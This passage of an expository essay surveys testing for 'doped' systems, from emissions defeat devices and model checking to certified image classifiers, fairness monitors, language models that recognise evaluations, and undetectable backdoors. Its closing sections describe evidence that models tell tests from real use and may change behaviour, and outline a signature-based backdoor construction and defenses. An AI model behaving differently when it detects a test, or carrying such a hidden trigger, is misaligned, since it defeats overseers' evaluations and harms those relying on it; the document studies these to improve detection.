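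The two formulas are slightly stricter than Definition 7 when a system has several possible outputs, because they require a single matching run for the whole drive, as the 2023 definition does. D'Argenio and colleagues nevertheless state that the formulas are equivalent to Definition 7.

### Why the matching run is a problem

A model checker examines every possible run of a finite model. For formulas that contain only "for all runs", it can again use self-composition, running two copies of the model side by side and searching for a step at which they violate the condition. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) points out that this is no harder, in computational complexity, than checking an ordinary LTL formula.

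This changes when the formula says "there exists a run". To refute the formula for robust cleanness, the checker has to find two runs π₁ and π₂ and show that no run π₂′ matches. One failed candidate for π₂′ doesn't rule out the others, so the checker has to keep track of every state that a still-matching run might have reached. A model with 20 states has about a million sets of states, and each further state doubles the number.

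In theory, the memory needed rises from logarithmic to polynomial in the size of the model. In practice it was worse because, according to Coenen and colleagues, the only known algorithm first had to construct the system's complement, a description of everything the system can't do. They call this "completely impractical for realistic systems".

### The toy controllers in a model checker

In 2017, D'Argenio and colleagues used the model checker MCHyper, which accepted only formulas that did not mix "for all" and "there exists", so they replaced their formulas by hand with simpler ones that were at least as hard to satisfy.

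The clean controller was checked against a simpler formula, with π₂ in place of π₂′. This formula requires every run near the test to stay within κ_o of every standard run, even when random variation causes the difference. MCHyper confirmed that the controller satisfies it, which proves the original formula too. A negative result would have been inconclusive, because a clean system with enough random variation also fails the simpler formula.

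Showing that the doped controller is doped requires proving the negation, that there are runs π₁ and π₂ for which no π₂′ matches. The two runs were chosen by hand, with the throttle held at 1 (or 0.1) in π₁ and at 2 in π₂. MCHyper then had to confirm that such runs exist and that all runs with these throttle positions violate the condition. This is plausible because the doped controller never emits more than 0.55 at a throttle of 1 and never less than 1.8 at a throttle of 2. The outputs therefore differ by at least 1.25, which is more than the κ_o of 1.1.

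A model checker of this kind needs a finite list of values, so D'Argenio and colleagues rounded the throttle to steps of 0.1 and tried two step sizes for NOx. Each running time reported for the doped controller is a range over four checks. The gate counts are for the circuits MCHyper used to check robust cleanness.

| Controller | NOx step | Transitions in the model | Logic gates | Robustly clean, seconds | f-clean, seconds |
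|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.05 | 1,436 | 9,749 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| Clean | 0.00625 | 60,648 | 505,123 | 22.19 | 21.74 |
| Doped | 0.05 | 3,756 | 27,574 | 1.56 to 1.68 | 1.71 to 1.77 |
| Doped | 0.00625 | 175,944 | 1,623,679 | 92.8 to 102.07 | 95.29 to 97.48 |

These times are from a MacBook Air with 4 gigabytes of memory, so a better computer would have shortened them. Their growth is more worrying, because making the NOx step eight times finer multiplied the clean model's transitions by 42 and its checking time by 24. Each transition pairs a NOx value with the one that follows it, so eight times as many values can mean up to 64 times as many transitions.

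This controller reads only the throttle and its own last NOx measurement. If it also read the outside temperature in 20 steps, the number of transitions could grow another twentyfold, and a real engine controller reads many more sensors. D'Argenio and colleagues write that the complexity seriously limits where the technique can be applied.

### Better tools for the same formula

Coenen and colleagues treat the formula as a game. One player builds the run π₂ step by step, and the other has to answer each step with a step of π₂′. If the second player has a strategy that always wins, a matching run always exists and the formula is true. Replacing π₂′ with π₂, as was done in 2017, amounts to the simplest strategy, copying every move. Coenen and colleagues extended MCHyper to search for a strategy automatically. A user can also supply one, which leaves only a "for all" problem that takes little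 computation.

The second player can lose even though the formula is true. Suppose a car emits either 1 or 2 milligrams per second from the second minute on. On the test cycle, the rate is decided at random when the engine starts, and on a nearby drive only after a minute. Every nearby run has a matching standard run, but the player has to choose it a minute before the nearby run's rate is decided. Coenen and colleagues solve this with prophecy variables, which give the player information about the future without changing what the system does.

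*AutoHyper* (2023) presents the first complete model checker for HyperLTL formulas with any combination of "for all" and "there exists" quantifiers. Users don't have to supply a simplified formula, a strategy or a prophecy. In its experiments, searching for strategies performed worse than comparing the sets of possible runs directly, although theory had suggested the opposite. Such a tool would make the manual work of 2017 unnecessary, but it still needs a finite model of the system, which an outsider testing a car does not have.

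### The most permissive clean system

Testing usually compares a product with a specification. Biewer and colleagues construct their specification from the contract and call it the largest implementation. It is an imaginary, robustly clean system that can do everything any robustly clean system could do under the same contract.

The largest implementation is built one step at a time. At each step, the relevant standard inputs are those from which the run so far has never been more than κ_i away. The implementation can produce an output o if, for each of these inputs, some standard run with that input has an output at this step within κ_o of o. If no such inputs remain, it can produce any output.

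Suppose a car has one test cycle, on which it emits 180 mg/km of NOx, and κ_o is 180. At the end of any drive within κ_i of the cycle, the largest implementation may have emitted anything from 0 to 360 mg/km, and after other drives any amount. No real car varies this much, but every clean car's results fall within these limits, so a result outside them shows that a car isn't clean. If a drive is close to several standard inputs, the output has to meet the limits set by all of them, and a contradictory contract may leave no permitted output.

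Silence again counts as an output, infinitely far from all others. Otherwise, a printer that ignored a print job without turning on its warning lamp would produce no output for a tester to object to.

### The test, step by step

The test algorithm keeps a history of all inputs and outputs so far, which is empty at the start. At each step it has three options:

1. It ends the test and reports a pass.
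2. If no output is waiting, it chooses the next input, sends it to the system and adds it to the history.
3. It reads the next output. If none arrives within a set time, it records silence. It then works out which outputs the largest implementation could produce after this history. If the actual output is among them, it adds the output to the history and continues; if not, it reports a failure.

The basic version doesn't specify how to choose the option and input, so the tester can choose at random or by a rule. For SineNEDC, the wavy version of the test cycle, the rule is to choose option 2 for the first 1,180 steps, sending the prescribed speed each time, then choose option 3 and read the NOx.

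In general, no computer can run this algorithm, because finding the permitted outputs would mean comparing all the standard runs, which are infinitely long. Biewer and colleagues therefore limit the length of a test and round inputs and outputs to finitely many values. With a limit of 1,181 steps, the algorithm covers the 1,180 speeds of one NEDC, plus one NOx result.

To allow for driving errors, the tester records the speeds driven and feeds them back into the algorithm with the measured output. The verdict then applies to the actual drive, even if that differs from the planned one.

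### What a failure proves

Biewer and colleagues prove that a robustly clean system passes every test the algorithm can generate. A system that fails even one test is therefore not clean under that contract. The tester does not need to find the defeat device or know how it detects the official test.

Passing tests does not prove that a system is clean. A tester can try only some of the infinitely many drives near the test cycle. Even with unlimited time, passing every test would not be enough. The phone that reaches 533 MHz only in benchmark programs would pass them all, because no number of runs at 480 MHz in a game can rule out 533 MHz there. A system with only one output per input avoids this second problem, but it still has infinitely many inputs to test.

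The proof that a failed test shows a system is not clean also assumes that the contract contains every output the system can produce on the standard inputs. Suppose a car emits 180 mg/km on one run of the cycle but could have emitted 250. If the output tolerance κ_o is 180 mg/km, a result of 400 on a nearby drive is too far from 180 but not from 250, so a tester who has seen only the first run would conclude too soon that the car is not clean. In their later work, Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) let the contract state which outputs count as standard, even if the system can produce others. This makes the verdict definite, but a car with variable emissions might then fail on a repeat of the official test.

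### The van on the dynamometer

In 2019, Biewer and colleagues reported tests of this kind with a Nissan NV200 Evalia. Software controls how much exhaust gas the van's engine recirculates. Recirculation can reduce performance, especially at higher speeds, so a manufacturer might be tempted to recirculate less gas outside the test.

The contract set κ_i at 15 km/h and κ_o at 180 mg/km. Besides the NEDC, the tests used SineNEDC and PowerNEDC, which raises one acceleration in each of the four urban patterns from 0.94 to 1.5 m/s².

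| Cycle | NOx, mg/km | Above the NEDC result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEDC | 180 | | reference |
| PowerNEDC | 204 | 24 | pass |
| SineNEDC | 584 | 404 | fail |

Both variations stayed within 15 km/h of the NEDC as driven. On SineNEDC, the van emitted 3.24 times as much NOx as on the NEDC and exceeded the contract's maximum of 360 mg/km by 224 mg/km.

An incomplete set of standard outputs is unlikely to explain this. For 584 mg/km to be within κ_o of a standard output, the van would have to be able to emit at least 404 mg/km on the NEDC itself. That is five times the legal limit, so this explanation would be a poor defence.

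As in the 2020 tests, the van's NEDC result did not match its data sheet. Biewer and colleagues suspect that their setup lacked calibration and the optimisations a manufacturer would make for an official test. This has less effect on the comparison between the three drives, because they all used the same setup.

### The missing acceleration

A better defence for the manufacturer is that frequent acceleration can raise NOx without any cheating software, and the input distance compares only speeds. The wave in SineNEDC changes the acceleration by up to about 0.7 m/s² and repeats every 12.6 seconds, so the driver speeds up and slows down more than 90 extra times over the whole cycle.

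PowerNEDC, which the van passed, also contains harder acceleration, but it is a weak control because it has only four such accelerations. The increase of 24 mg/km may be variation between runs, since one cold run of the NEDC in the 2020 tests exceeded the reference by 47 mg/km. If the increase is real, it helps the manufacturer. Over 11 kilometres it comes to roughly 270 milligrams, or almost 70 for each harder acceleration. Ninety accelerations at that rate would add more than 500 mg/km, more than the excess on SineNEDC. The two kinds of acceleration differ too much for this to be a serious estimate, but it shows that PowerNEDC can't rule out the innocent explanation.

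Biewer and colleagues reply that their contract was generous. That is a good answer to objections about measurement error or ordinary variation between runs. It is a weaker answer to the objection about acceleration, because a large κ_o protects a clean car only if it exceeds the effect the ignored condition can have on NOx. We can't tell whether 180 mg/km is generous for SineNEDC without knowing how an engine without a defeat device behaves on it.

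Driving SineNEDC in several comparable cars would directly test whether acceleration explains the van's result. If NOx rose by half in most of them but more than tripled in the van, acceleration alone would be a poor explanation. Alternatively, a contract could include acceleration in the distance, and the tester could look for a gentler cycle on which the van still fails. The current result justifies asking the manufacturer for an explanation, but does not establish that the software recognises the test.

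### Searching for a drive that fails

The 2019 algorithm checks a drive but does not choose which drive to try, so Biewer and colleagues had to think of SineNEDC themselves. For their 2023 article, they used probabilistic falsification, which searches for a failing input automatically. They also applied it to a fairness monitor for scoring systems.

The search requires a measure of how close each drive came to breaking the contract, but HyperLTL gives only true-or-false answers. Biewer and colleagues therefore rewrote the definitions in HyperSTL, a similar logic for real-valued signals such as speed and NOx. Each formula has a numerical value, called its robustness, as well as a truth value. Robustness is positive when the formula is true with some margin and negative when it is false. The robustness of "A and B" is the smaller of the two values, because both parts must hold. For "for all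 runs", it is the lowest value over all runs, or the limit that the values approach, and for "there exists a run", it is the highest.

Searching for matching runs would be as hard here as in HyperLTL. But an emissions test has a finite list of standard runs, often just one. For the condition that forbids new behaviour, the matching run has to come from that list, so the computer can attach all the standard runs to the drive in question and go through them one by one. This is self-composition once more, and it leaves a formula about a single, combined run. The condition that forbids losing behaviour doesn't simplify in this way, because its matching run has to come from the system under test. (For comparisons with a time tolerance, as in the 2022 case study, Biewer and colleagues added an operator that stores a moment so that the formula can refer back to it.)

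With one test cycle, and if the search considers only drives within κ_i of it, the robustness of a drive is

R = κ_o − |o_NEDC − o|,

where o_NEDC is the NOx on the cycle and o is the NOx on the drive. In the van's tests, R would be 180 − 24 = 156 for PowerNEDC and 180 − 404 = −224 for SineNEDC.

The search starts with some drive and repeats the following steps:

1. Change the current drive slightly to get a new one.
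2. Calculate R for the new drive.
3. If R is no higher than before, continue with the new drive.
4. If R is higher by an amount Δ, continue with the new drive only with probability exp(−βΔ), and otherwise keep the old one.
5. Stop when R is no longer positive.

The fourth step sometimes accepts a worse drive, so that the search does not get stuck where every small change makes the drive worse but a larger one would improve it. The number β controls how often this happens. With β = 0.05, for example, the search accepts a drive that is worse by 20 mg/km about 37 per cent of the time.

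Without the restriction to drives within κ_i, most of the search would be wasted, because a high R could mean either that a drive was too far from the cycle or that it was just too clean. The restriction can hide a violation in rare cases. Biewer and colleagues give the example of a contract for fuel consumption and a car that uses so much fuel on a drive near the cycle that its tank runs dry. The car stops before the end and is then too far from the prescribed speed, so the search excludes the drive, even though the car broke the contract while it was still moving.

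### Two Audis

A search may need thousands of drives. Biewer and colleagues stopped theirs after 3,000. Driving the NEDC that many times would take 41 days non-stop, plus the hours a car has to stand before each test, so they used a predictor instead of a car. For any speed and acceleration, it averages all the NOx values recorded on earlier trips when the speed was within 2 km/h and the acceleration within 2 m/s² of those values.

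The recordings came from road trips in two Audi A6 diesels, one registered in 2020 and its successor registered in 2021. An app read the data from the cars' diagnostic ports. Biewer and colleagues kept κ_i at 15 km/h. For κ_o they used the margin by which the road limits they assumed, 168 and 120 mg/km, exceed the laboratory limit of 80. (The limit of 120 corresponds to the planned factor of 1.5, which never applied.)

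| | Audi from 2020 | Audi from 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted NOx on the NEDC, mg/km | 86 | 9 |
| κ_o, mg/km | 88 | 40 |
| Highest permitted NOx, mg/km | 174 | 49 |
| Predicted NOx on the worst drive found, mg/km | 182 | 11 |
| Lowest robustness R | −8 | 38 |

The search found a cycle on which the older Audi is predicted to violate the contract. For the newer one, 100 independent attempts found nothing close to a violation. All these figures are predictions, including those for the NEDC, and Biewer and colleagues left driving the two cycles in real cars to future work.

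The older car's violation is small, at 8 mg/km or less than 5 per cent above the maximum, and the search looks for the drive with the most extreme prediction, so it also tends to pick drives on which the predictor is wrong. The predictor treats acceleration very coarsely. Its value for a steady speed includes moments when the car was accelerating at up to 2 m/s², harder than the strongest acceleration added in PowerNEDC. It also takes no account of what happened earlier in the trip, so it could not detect a timer that turns down the exhaust cleaning after 1,180 seconds, or Volkswagen's acoustic condition.

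Predicting the reference from road data is an even bigger problem. If a car recognised the NEDC and ran clean only during that test, the road trips would contain only its dirtier behaviour. The predicted NEDC result would then be too high, largely hiding the difference between test and road that the method is meant to detect. This hardly matters for the newer Audi, because its predicted emissions are very low on every drive. For the older one, a single real NEDC on a dynamometer would provide a proper reference.

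Biewer and colleagues propose a cycle that would correct some of these errors. Testers record a car in ordinary use, train a predictor on the recordings, use it to search by computer for a drive that should fail, and then drive it in the real car. If the car fails, the violation no longer depends on the predictor. If it passes, they add the new measurements to the data and search again. A neural network could replace the simple average as the predictor, and it might also learn how NOx depends on earlier parts of a trip.

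## Learned classifiers, scoring systems and language models

The programmers of Volkswagen's engine software wrote its acoustic condition as explicit rules, which other people could later find in the firmware. A learned model contains few such rules. Its developers choose a structure with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and a training program changes these numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. A definition of clean behaviour that refers only to inputs and outputs still applies to the learned model, but the contract is difficult to write because "close" is much harder to define for photographs, job applicants or conversations than for two drives.

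### Image classifiers

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "cat" or "lorry", to a picture. Its standard inputs are the fixed set of test images on which researchers evaluate it. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) calls a classifier F locally robust at an image x if F(x′) = F(x) for every image x′ within distance ε of x. This is robust cleanness with κ_i = ε and κ_o = 0, where the output distance is 0 for equal labels and 1 for different ones.

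The definition doesn't require the label to be right, so a classifier that labels every image "cat" is robust everywhere. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no image within ε gets a different label.

Each pixel has three colour values, which run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. Two distances between images are common. The L∞ distance is the largest change in any single value, and the L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The table gives recent results for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger images and a thousand classes. The L∞ results are from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), and the L2 results are from Hu and colleagues.

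| Images | Distance | κ_i | Correct on unchanged images, % | Certified, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 2/255 | 79.2 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 8/255 | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 36/255 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 108/255 | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet | L2 | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | L2 | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

For an L∞ tolerance of 8/255, an older network with a specialised structure does better, at 40.4 per cent. That is still low for a task with ten classes and changes that people barely notice.

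Hu and colleagues get their proofs from a Lipschitz constant. A classifier with two labels can choose between them by the sign of a score f(x). If f has Lipschitz constant K, the score can't reach zero within a distance of |f(x)|/K, so the label can't change there. With a score of 0.3 and K = 1, every image within 0.3 of x gets the same label. The usual bound on K for a network is the product of its layers' constants, which can be far too high. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, even if the true constant is 3. Hu and colleagues avoid this by building the network from layers that never increase distances, so K is 1.

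Randomised smoothing, described for text in the section on continuous and discrete inputs, also works for images, where it adds random noise instead of deleting characters. It needs no special network, but it is slow. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures with up to 100,000 noisy copies of each took more than 1,500 hours of GPU time.

A classifier may also be robust even if nobody can prove it. Melis and colleagues trained one network on deliberately altered images. At a tolerance of 2/255, it labelled 72.4 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and kept those labels under a strong set of attacks. But a verifier run on the first ten images could not finish a proof for any of them within 1,000 seconds. They then trained a second network to imitate the first while keeping its behaviour easy to verify. The second network resisted the attacks on 68.4 per cent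 of the images, and the verifier certified 65.1 per cent. However, its accuracy on unchanged images was 79.2 per cent, compared with 88.7 per cent for the first network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) calls complete verification a major computational bottleneck for further progress.

### Pixel distance and human similarity

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. If someone brightens every value by one step out of 255, nobody will see the difference, but the L2 distance is √3072/255, or about 55/255. A contract with a tolerance of 36/255 therefore doesn't cover the brighter picture, although it covers one in which a single colour value has changed by 36 steps. If a picture consists of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel flips every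 value and produces the largest possible distance.

The opposite error occurs when two images differ in a way that matters but are only a small pixel distance apart. Suppose a hairline fracture in an X-ray is only five grey levels darker than the bone around it. With an L∞ tolerance of 8/255, the contract requires the same label for this X-ray and for a copy with the fracture painted over. At a tolerance of 0.5, a uniformly grey picture is within tolerance of every test image, so a classifier that satisfied the contract would have to give every test image the same label, whether it showed a cat or a lorry.

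Pixel distance is therefore most useful with a small tolerance, for changes that clearly should not matter. A label change within that tolerance is hard to defend, but if the classifier passes, we still don't know how it handles fog, a rotated camera or a different breed of cat.

The test images also cover much less than a test cycle does. A driver can deliberately stay within 15 km/h of the NEDC, but a new photograph is almost never within 8/255 of a test image, so the contract, taken literally, covers almost none of the pictures that users will take. A certified accuracy of 36 per cent is more informative as a statistical estimate that a proof should be possible for about 36 per cent of new pictures from the same source. A user can also ask for a certificate for a new picture, which then becomes the standard input. The certificate shows that the label is stable, but nobody has checked that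 the label is right.

### Similar people, similar scores

Banks, employers and universities use software that gives people scores. In 2012, Dwork and colleagues proposed that such software should treat similar people similarly, a requirement known as individual fairness. Biewer and colleagues state it in their 2023 article as a Lipschitz condition. A scoring program P is fair if, for any two inputs i₁ and i₂,

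d_Out(P(i₁), P(i₂)) ≤ L · d_In(i₁, i₂).

This is an f-clean contract with f(d) = L · d in which every possible input is a standard input.

Biewer and colleagues consider a limit of the form L · d, where d is the distance between two applicants, too rigid. For example, a program might round its scores to whole points, with d being the difference in average grades. Two applicants whose averages differ by 0.01 can then score one point apart, so L has to be at least 100. But this allows a difference of 100 points between applicants who are one whole grade apart. The limit f(d) = 1 + 10 · d solves this, since it allows the rounding error but only 11 points for a whole grade.

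They also object to comparing every possible input with every other. Many inputs describe nobody who could exist, and a program that would treat two imaginary people unfairly has not yet harmed anyone. In their own definition, one side of each comparison is a real applicant. Let I be the set of actual inputs. P is func-fair if, for every i in I and every possible input i′,

d_Out(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ f(d_In(i, i′)).

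The second input may still be invented. If the program compared only real applicants, it could not detect unfair treatment of one person unless a suitable second person also applied.

The applicants take the place of the standard inputs, but they aren't part of the contract, because somebody who knew the applicants could tailor the rules to them. A more important difference from the car is that the car's result on the test cycle is the accepted reference for its other results, whereas an applicant's score is itself in doubt. When two scores are too far apart, the definition can't be used to tell which one is wrong.

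### The admission monitor

Biewer and colleagues illustrate this with an invented university that uses a program to score applicants for a computer science PhD. The program bases each score on the rank of the applicant's last university, their average grade and their result in a standardised test. An employee called Unica rejects everyone below a certain score unless she finds a fault in the scoring. Checking every application by hand would defeat the purpose of the program, so a monitor searches for suspicious cases.

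For each applicant i, the monitor invents other applicants i′ and calculates

F = f(d_In(i, i′)) − d_Out(P(i), P(i′)).

F is negative if the scores differ by more than the contract allows. The monitor looks for the lowest F with the same kind of random search as for the two Audis, but it can run the scoring program itself instead of a prediction. When its time is up, it shows Unica the invented applicant with the lowest F, and divides F by the allowed difference so that she can compare cases. If the contract allows 5 points and the scores are 20 points apart, F is −15 and Unica sees −3, so the difference is four times the limit.

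This division can mislead her, because the monitor searches for the lowest F before dividing. Suppose one invented applicant is almost identical to the real one, and their scores differ by 3 points where the contract permits 1. Another invented applicant is very different from the real one, and their scores differ by 23 points where the contract permits 20. The monitor reports the second, with a value of −0.15, although the first would have given −2 and is much stronger evidence of unfairness.

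In the example, 4,096 people apply and the monitor issues three warnings.

- Alexa has a low score and would be rejected. Her invented counterpart differs from her only in having attended the university ranked immediately below hers, but scores well enough to stay in the running. Unica finds out that mostly people of colour attend Alexa's university, which is not true of the other one. The program may be discriminating by race although race is not one of its inputs.
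- John has an average score, and his counterpart's is much lower. Unica looks at his file and finds a notorious online university, poor grades and a test result of 13 per cent. She concludes that the program overrated him and rejects him.
- Eugene has a top score, and his counterpart has only an average one. Unica suspects that Eugene's score is too high, but he would not have been rejected with the lower score either, so she does nothing.

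The same kind of warning thus leads to three different decisions, and the number alone doesn't determine any of them. If warnings were frequent or formed a pattern, Biewer and colleagues would expect Unica to stop using the program until someone has found the cause. The absence of a warning proves little, since the search may have missed an unfair comparison. The monitor also can't detect unfairness already in the grades or the ranking of universities, and it checks only whether the program treats similar people differently, not whether it treats people in very different situations the same.

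### No agreed measure of similarity

The main objection to individual fairness is that nobody agrees on the input distance, such as how many places in the university ranking correspond to one grade. A distance can also include the unfairness it is supposed to reveal. Alexa's university is only one place above her counterpart's, but if the ranking put universities with many students of colour 50 places lower, the contract could treat their students as very different from everyone else and permit a large difference in scores.

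Dwork and colleagues accepted that any distance used in practice would only approximate the true one, and suggested that a distance might be learned from data. That helps only if the data contain fair judgements of who is similar to whom. Biewer and colleagues reply that the choice of distance depends on the context and that a contract at least makes it explicit. They assign responsibility for a suitable choice to developers and to those who can enforce one, such as public authorities, but say it is still an open research question which contracts are suitable. They add that Unica can dismiss a warning based on a silly comparison.

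These replies make the problem manageable but do not solve it. I think it is best to write contracts only for the comparisons that people agree on. A committee may never settle how grades compare with rankings, but it can probably agree that one place in the ranking should not decide an application. The contract can set a limit for such pairs and none for the rest. This would have caught Alexa's case, but it would miss many subtler ones.

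### Language models that recognise tests

A language model continues or answers a text. Developers assess it with benchmarks, which are collections of prompts with a way of grading the answers. A benchmark may contain a thousand prompts, but users can send any text.

Many models can also tell a benchmark from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked twelve models up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether somebody really needed the answer. For six of the models, they first worked out which questions suited each one best.

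Each model's result is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The twelve models achieved between 0.76 and 0.89. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones, so later models may well do better still.

Some of this success may come from how the transcripts were selected. About three quarters of the test transcripts are chats, compared with just over half of the real ones, and calling every chat a test would give 0.60. Li and colleagues also found that a transcript's score depended on which model had written the replies. But these effects are too small to explain a result of 0.89.

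Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside six models whose weights are public. They compared each model's internal activity on 16 pairs of short texts, one of which said that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an evaluator. The average difference gave them a direction in the model's internal activity, and they checked whether the same direction separated real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark. At the best layer of each model it did, with a value above 0.7 on the same scale. (Choosing the best layer flatters the result somewhat.)

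The models rarely mentioned this in their answers. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers to benchmark questions from each model, and at least 93.9 per cent of them contained no sign that the model thought it was being tested. Reading a model's answers is therefore a poor way to find out whether it has recognised a test. But Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess the alignment of a leading model because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

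None of this shows that a model is doped, because a model that recognises every test but behaves the same anyway is clean. Volkswagen's software recognised the test and then changed the exhaust cleaning, and only the change broke the promise. Li and colleagues measured only recognition, and only when they asked for it. They cite other studies in which strengthening or suppressing models' internal signal for "this is a test" changed their safety-related behaviour. These studies suggest that recognition can affect behaviour, but they do not show how often it does so in ordinary use.

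### When is a request close to a test?

To find out whether a model behaves differently in tests, we have to compare a test prompt with a real request that is close to it. Edit distance is a poor measure of closeness here, because adding one "not" can reverse a request. Closeness also should not depend on whether the model can tell which prompt is the test. A contract that defined it that way would place no limits on how a model that recognised every test behaved in real use, since every real request would count as far from every test. Volkswagen could have used the same definition to excuse cars that detected emissions tests. How well a model can recognise a benchmark is still useful for judging the quality of the benchmark.

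It makes more sense to treat signs that a request is a test as a parameter of interest, like the brand of a printer cartridge. A tester would write the same request twice, for example once with an invented company and an obviously artificial file name and once with realistic details, and the model would have to respond to both in the same way.

It is hard to change the signs of a test without also changing the request. A model that deletes a clearly unimportant file in a test may be right to refuse when the file looks real. Somebody has to decide for each pair of cases whether the difference justifies different behaviour, as Unica does with her warnings.

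Another approach is to take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the new model write its own. The users' messages are real, but Li and colleagues found that the earlier replies reveal which older model wrote them. Even when they replaced the last nine messages, the older model's identity still explained about as much of the variation in the scores as before. They recommend using conversations with models from the same family, which aren't available for a completely new model.

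### When has an answer changed?

Most language models choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The Hausdorff distance, which the section on bounded deviation introduced for systems with several possible outputs, is useless if the model samples from all words without a cut-off, because every text then has a nonzero probability of appearing. The set of possible answers is the same for every prompt, so the distance is always zero and every model counts as clean.

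The contract therefore has to compare how often each kind of answer occurs. A tester can sort the answers into a few groups, such as "helped", "refused" and "lied", and define the output distance as the difference in one group's share between testing and real use. If a model lies in 2 per cent of its answers to test prompts and 3 per cent of its answers to matching real requests, the distance is one percentage point. Wording no longer matters, but the result now depends on who or what sorts the answers, often another language model.

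Detecting small differences also takes many answers. A tester needs about 3,800 of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a rate of 2 per cent from one of 3 per cent at the usual significance level. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 answers, a tester needs about 30,000 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once. A κ_o of one percentage point would permit this behaviour anyway, so a contract needs a much smaller tolerance for serious harm than for something like an unnecessary refusal.

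### Backdoors that testing can't find

A tester who collects enough answers can find behaviour that occurs occasionally and at random, but a model with a backdoor misbehaves only on inputs that contain a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that a dishonest developer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find.

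In their example, a bank pays a company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to sell a service that tells customers how to change a few insignificant digits in their application so that the program approves it. It uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but that anyone can check. In outline, the construction works like this:

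1. The company trains an honest classifier.
2. It adds a check of whether certain unimportant digits of the input form a valid signature for the rest.
3. If they don't, the program returns the honest classifier's answer. If they do, it returns the answer the company wants.

The bank would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two programs differ. If forgery is as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient method of trying out inputs will find such an input. Yet every loan application has a version very close to it that gets the opposite decision, so the program is doped around every standard input. A search like the one for the two Audis would not help either, because it relies on near misses to guide it towards a failure, and a signature that is almost right has no effect.

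Someone who can read the program might notice the check, so Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction, for a method of training that begins by drawing random numbers. The company trains the model correctly on the correct data but chooses the "random" numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern. Even with the complete model and its training data, an inspector could detect the pattern only by solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. The proof covers only certain simple learning methods, including, in a preliminary version, networks with one hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that no inspector can detect, even with unlimited computing power.

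The result also limits robustness certificates. No efficient verifier can certify every robust classifier and no others, because it could then distinguish a robust classifier without a backdoor from its backdoored version, which the result shows is impossible. The certificates for image classifiers remain valid, because those verifiers sometimes fail to certify a robust network. But if a verifier can't certify a network that somebody else has trained, the bank can't tell whether the network has a backdoor or is merely hard to verify.

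The bank could try to make a backdoor useless without finding it, for example by adding random noise to each application before classifying it. This works if the bank knows how much a trigger can change the input, but a company that knows how much noise to expect can design a larger trigger.

### Checking one input at a time

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. The defender no longer has to decide whether a model contains a backdoor, only whether the input it has just received is a trigger. They describe this as a game:

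1. The attacker chooses an honest function f from a known class of functions, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance selects a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the second function with the trigger, and has to say which.

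The defender sees the complete function and knows the class it comes from. If computing time is unlimited, the defender's success depends on how flexible the class is, as measured by its VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of two labels. The defender can win almost every time if ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. For a VC dimension of 1,000, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in a thousand.

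A backdoor is easier to detect when it changes a function's output on fewer inputs. To check an input, the defender learns a new function from a few examples of the suspicious function's behaviour, few enough that they probably include none of the changed outputs, and uses it to predict the input's label. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. If the majority label differs from the suspicious function's output, the input is probably a trigger. When the changed outputs are rarer, the defender can safely use more examples, which improves the predictions.

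With limited computing time, this works for every class that a program can learn efficiently. It fails for the class of all reasonably small circuits if certain cryptographic methods for scrambling programs are secure. Large neural networks are flexible enough for this failure to be a concern, although nobody expects ordinary training to produce such a scrambled program by accident.

Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, allow a much faster check. If all inputs are equally likely, a series of questions that very few inputs follow must be long. The defender only has to count the questions and reject the input if there are unusually many.

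All these defences depend on the trigger being chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, defence would be impossible. Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors because they resemble a model that cooperates when it notices signs of training and stops when those signs are missing. Such behaviour would arise from the training itself, without a dishonest developer planting it, so nothing would make its trigger random. Learning a new function from the model's behaviour might then reproduce the fault. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about methods that examine how a model arrives at its answer, as the check for decision trees does, but they have few examples so far.
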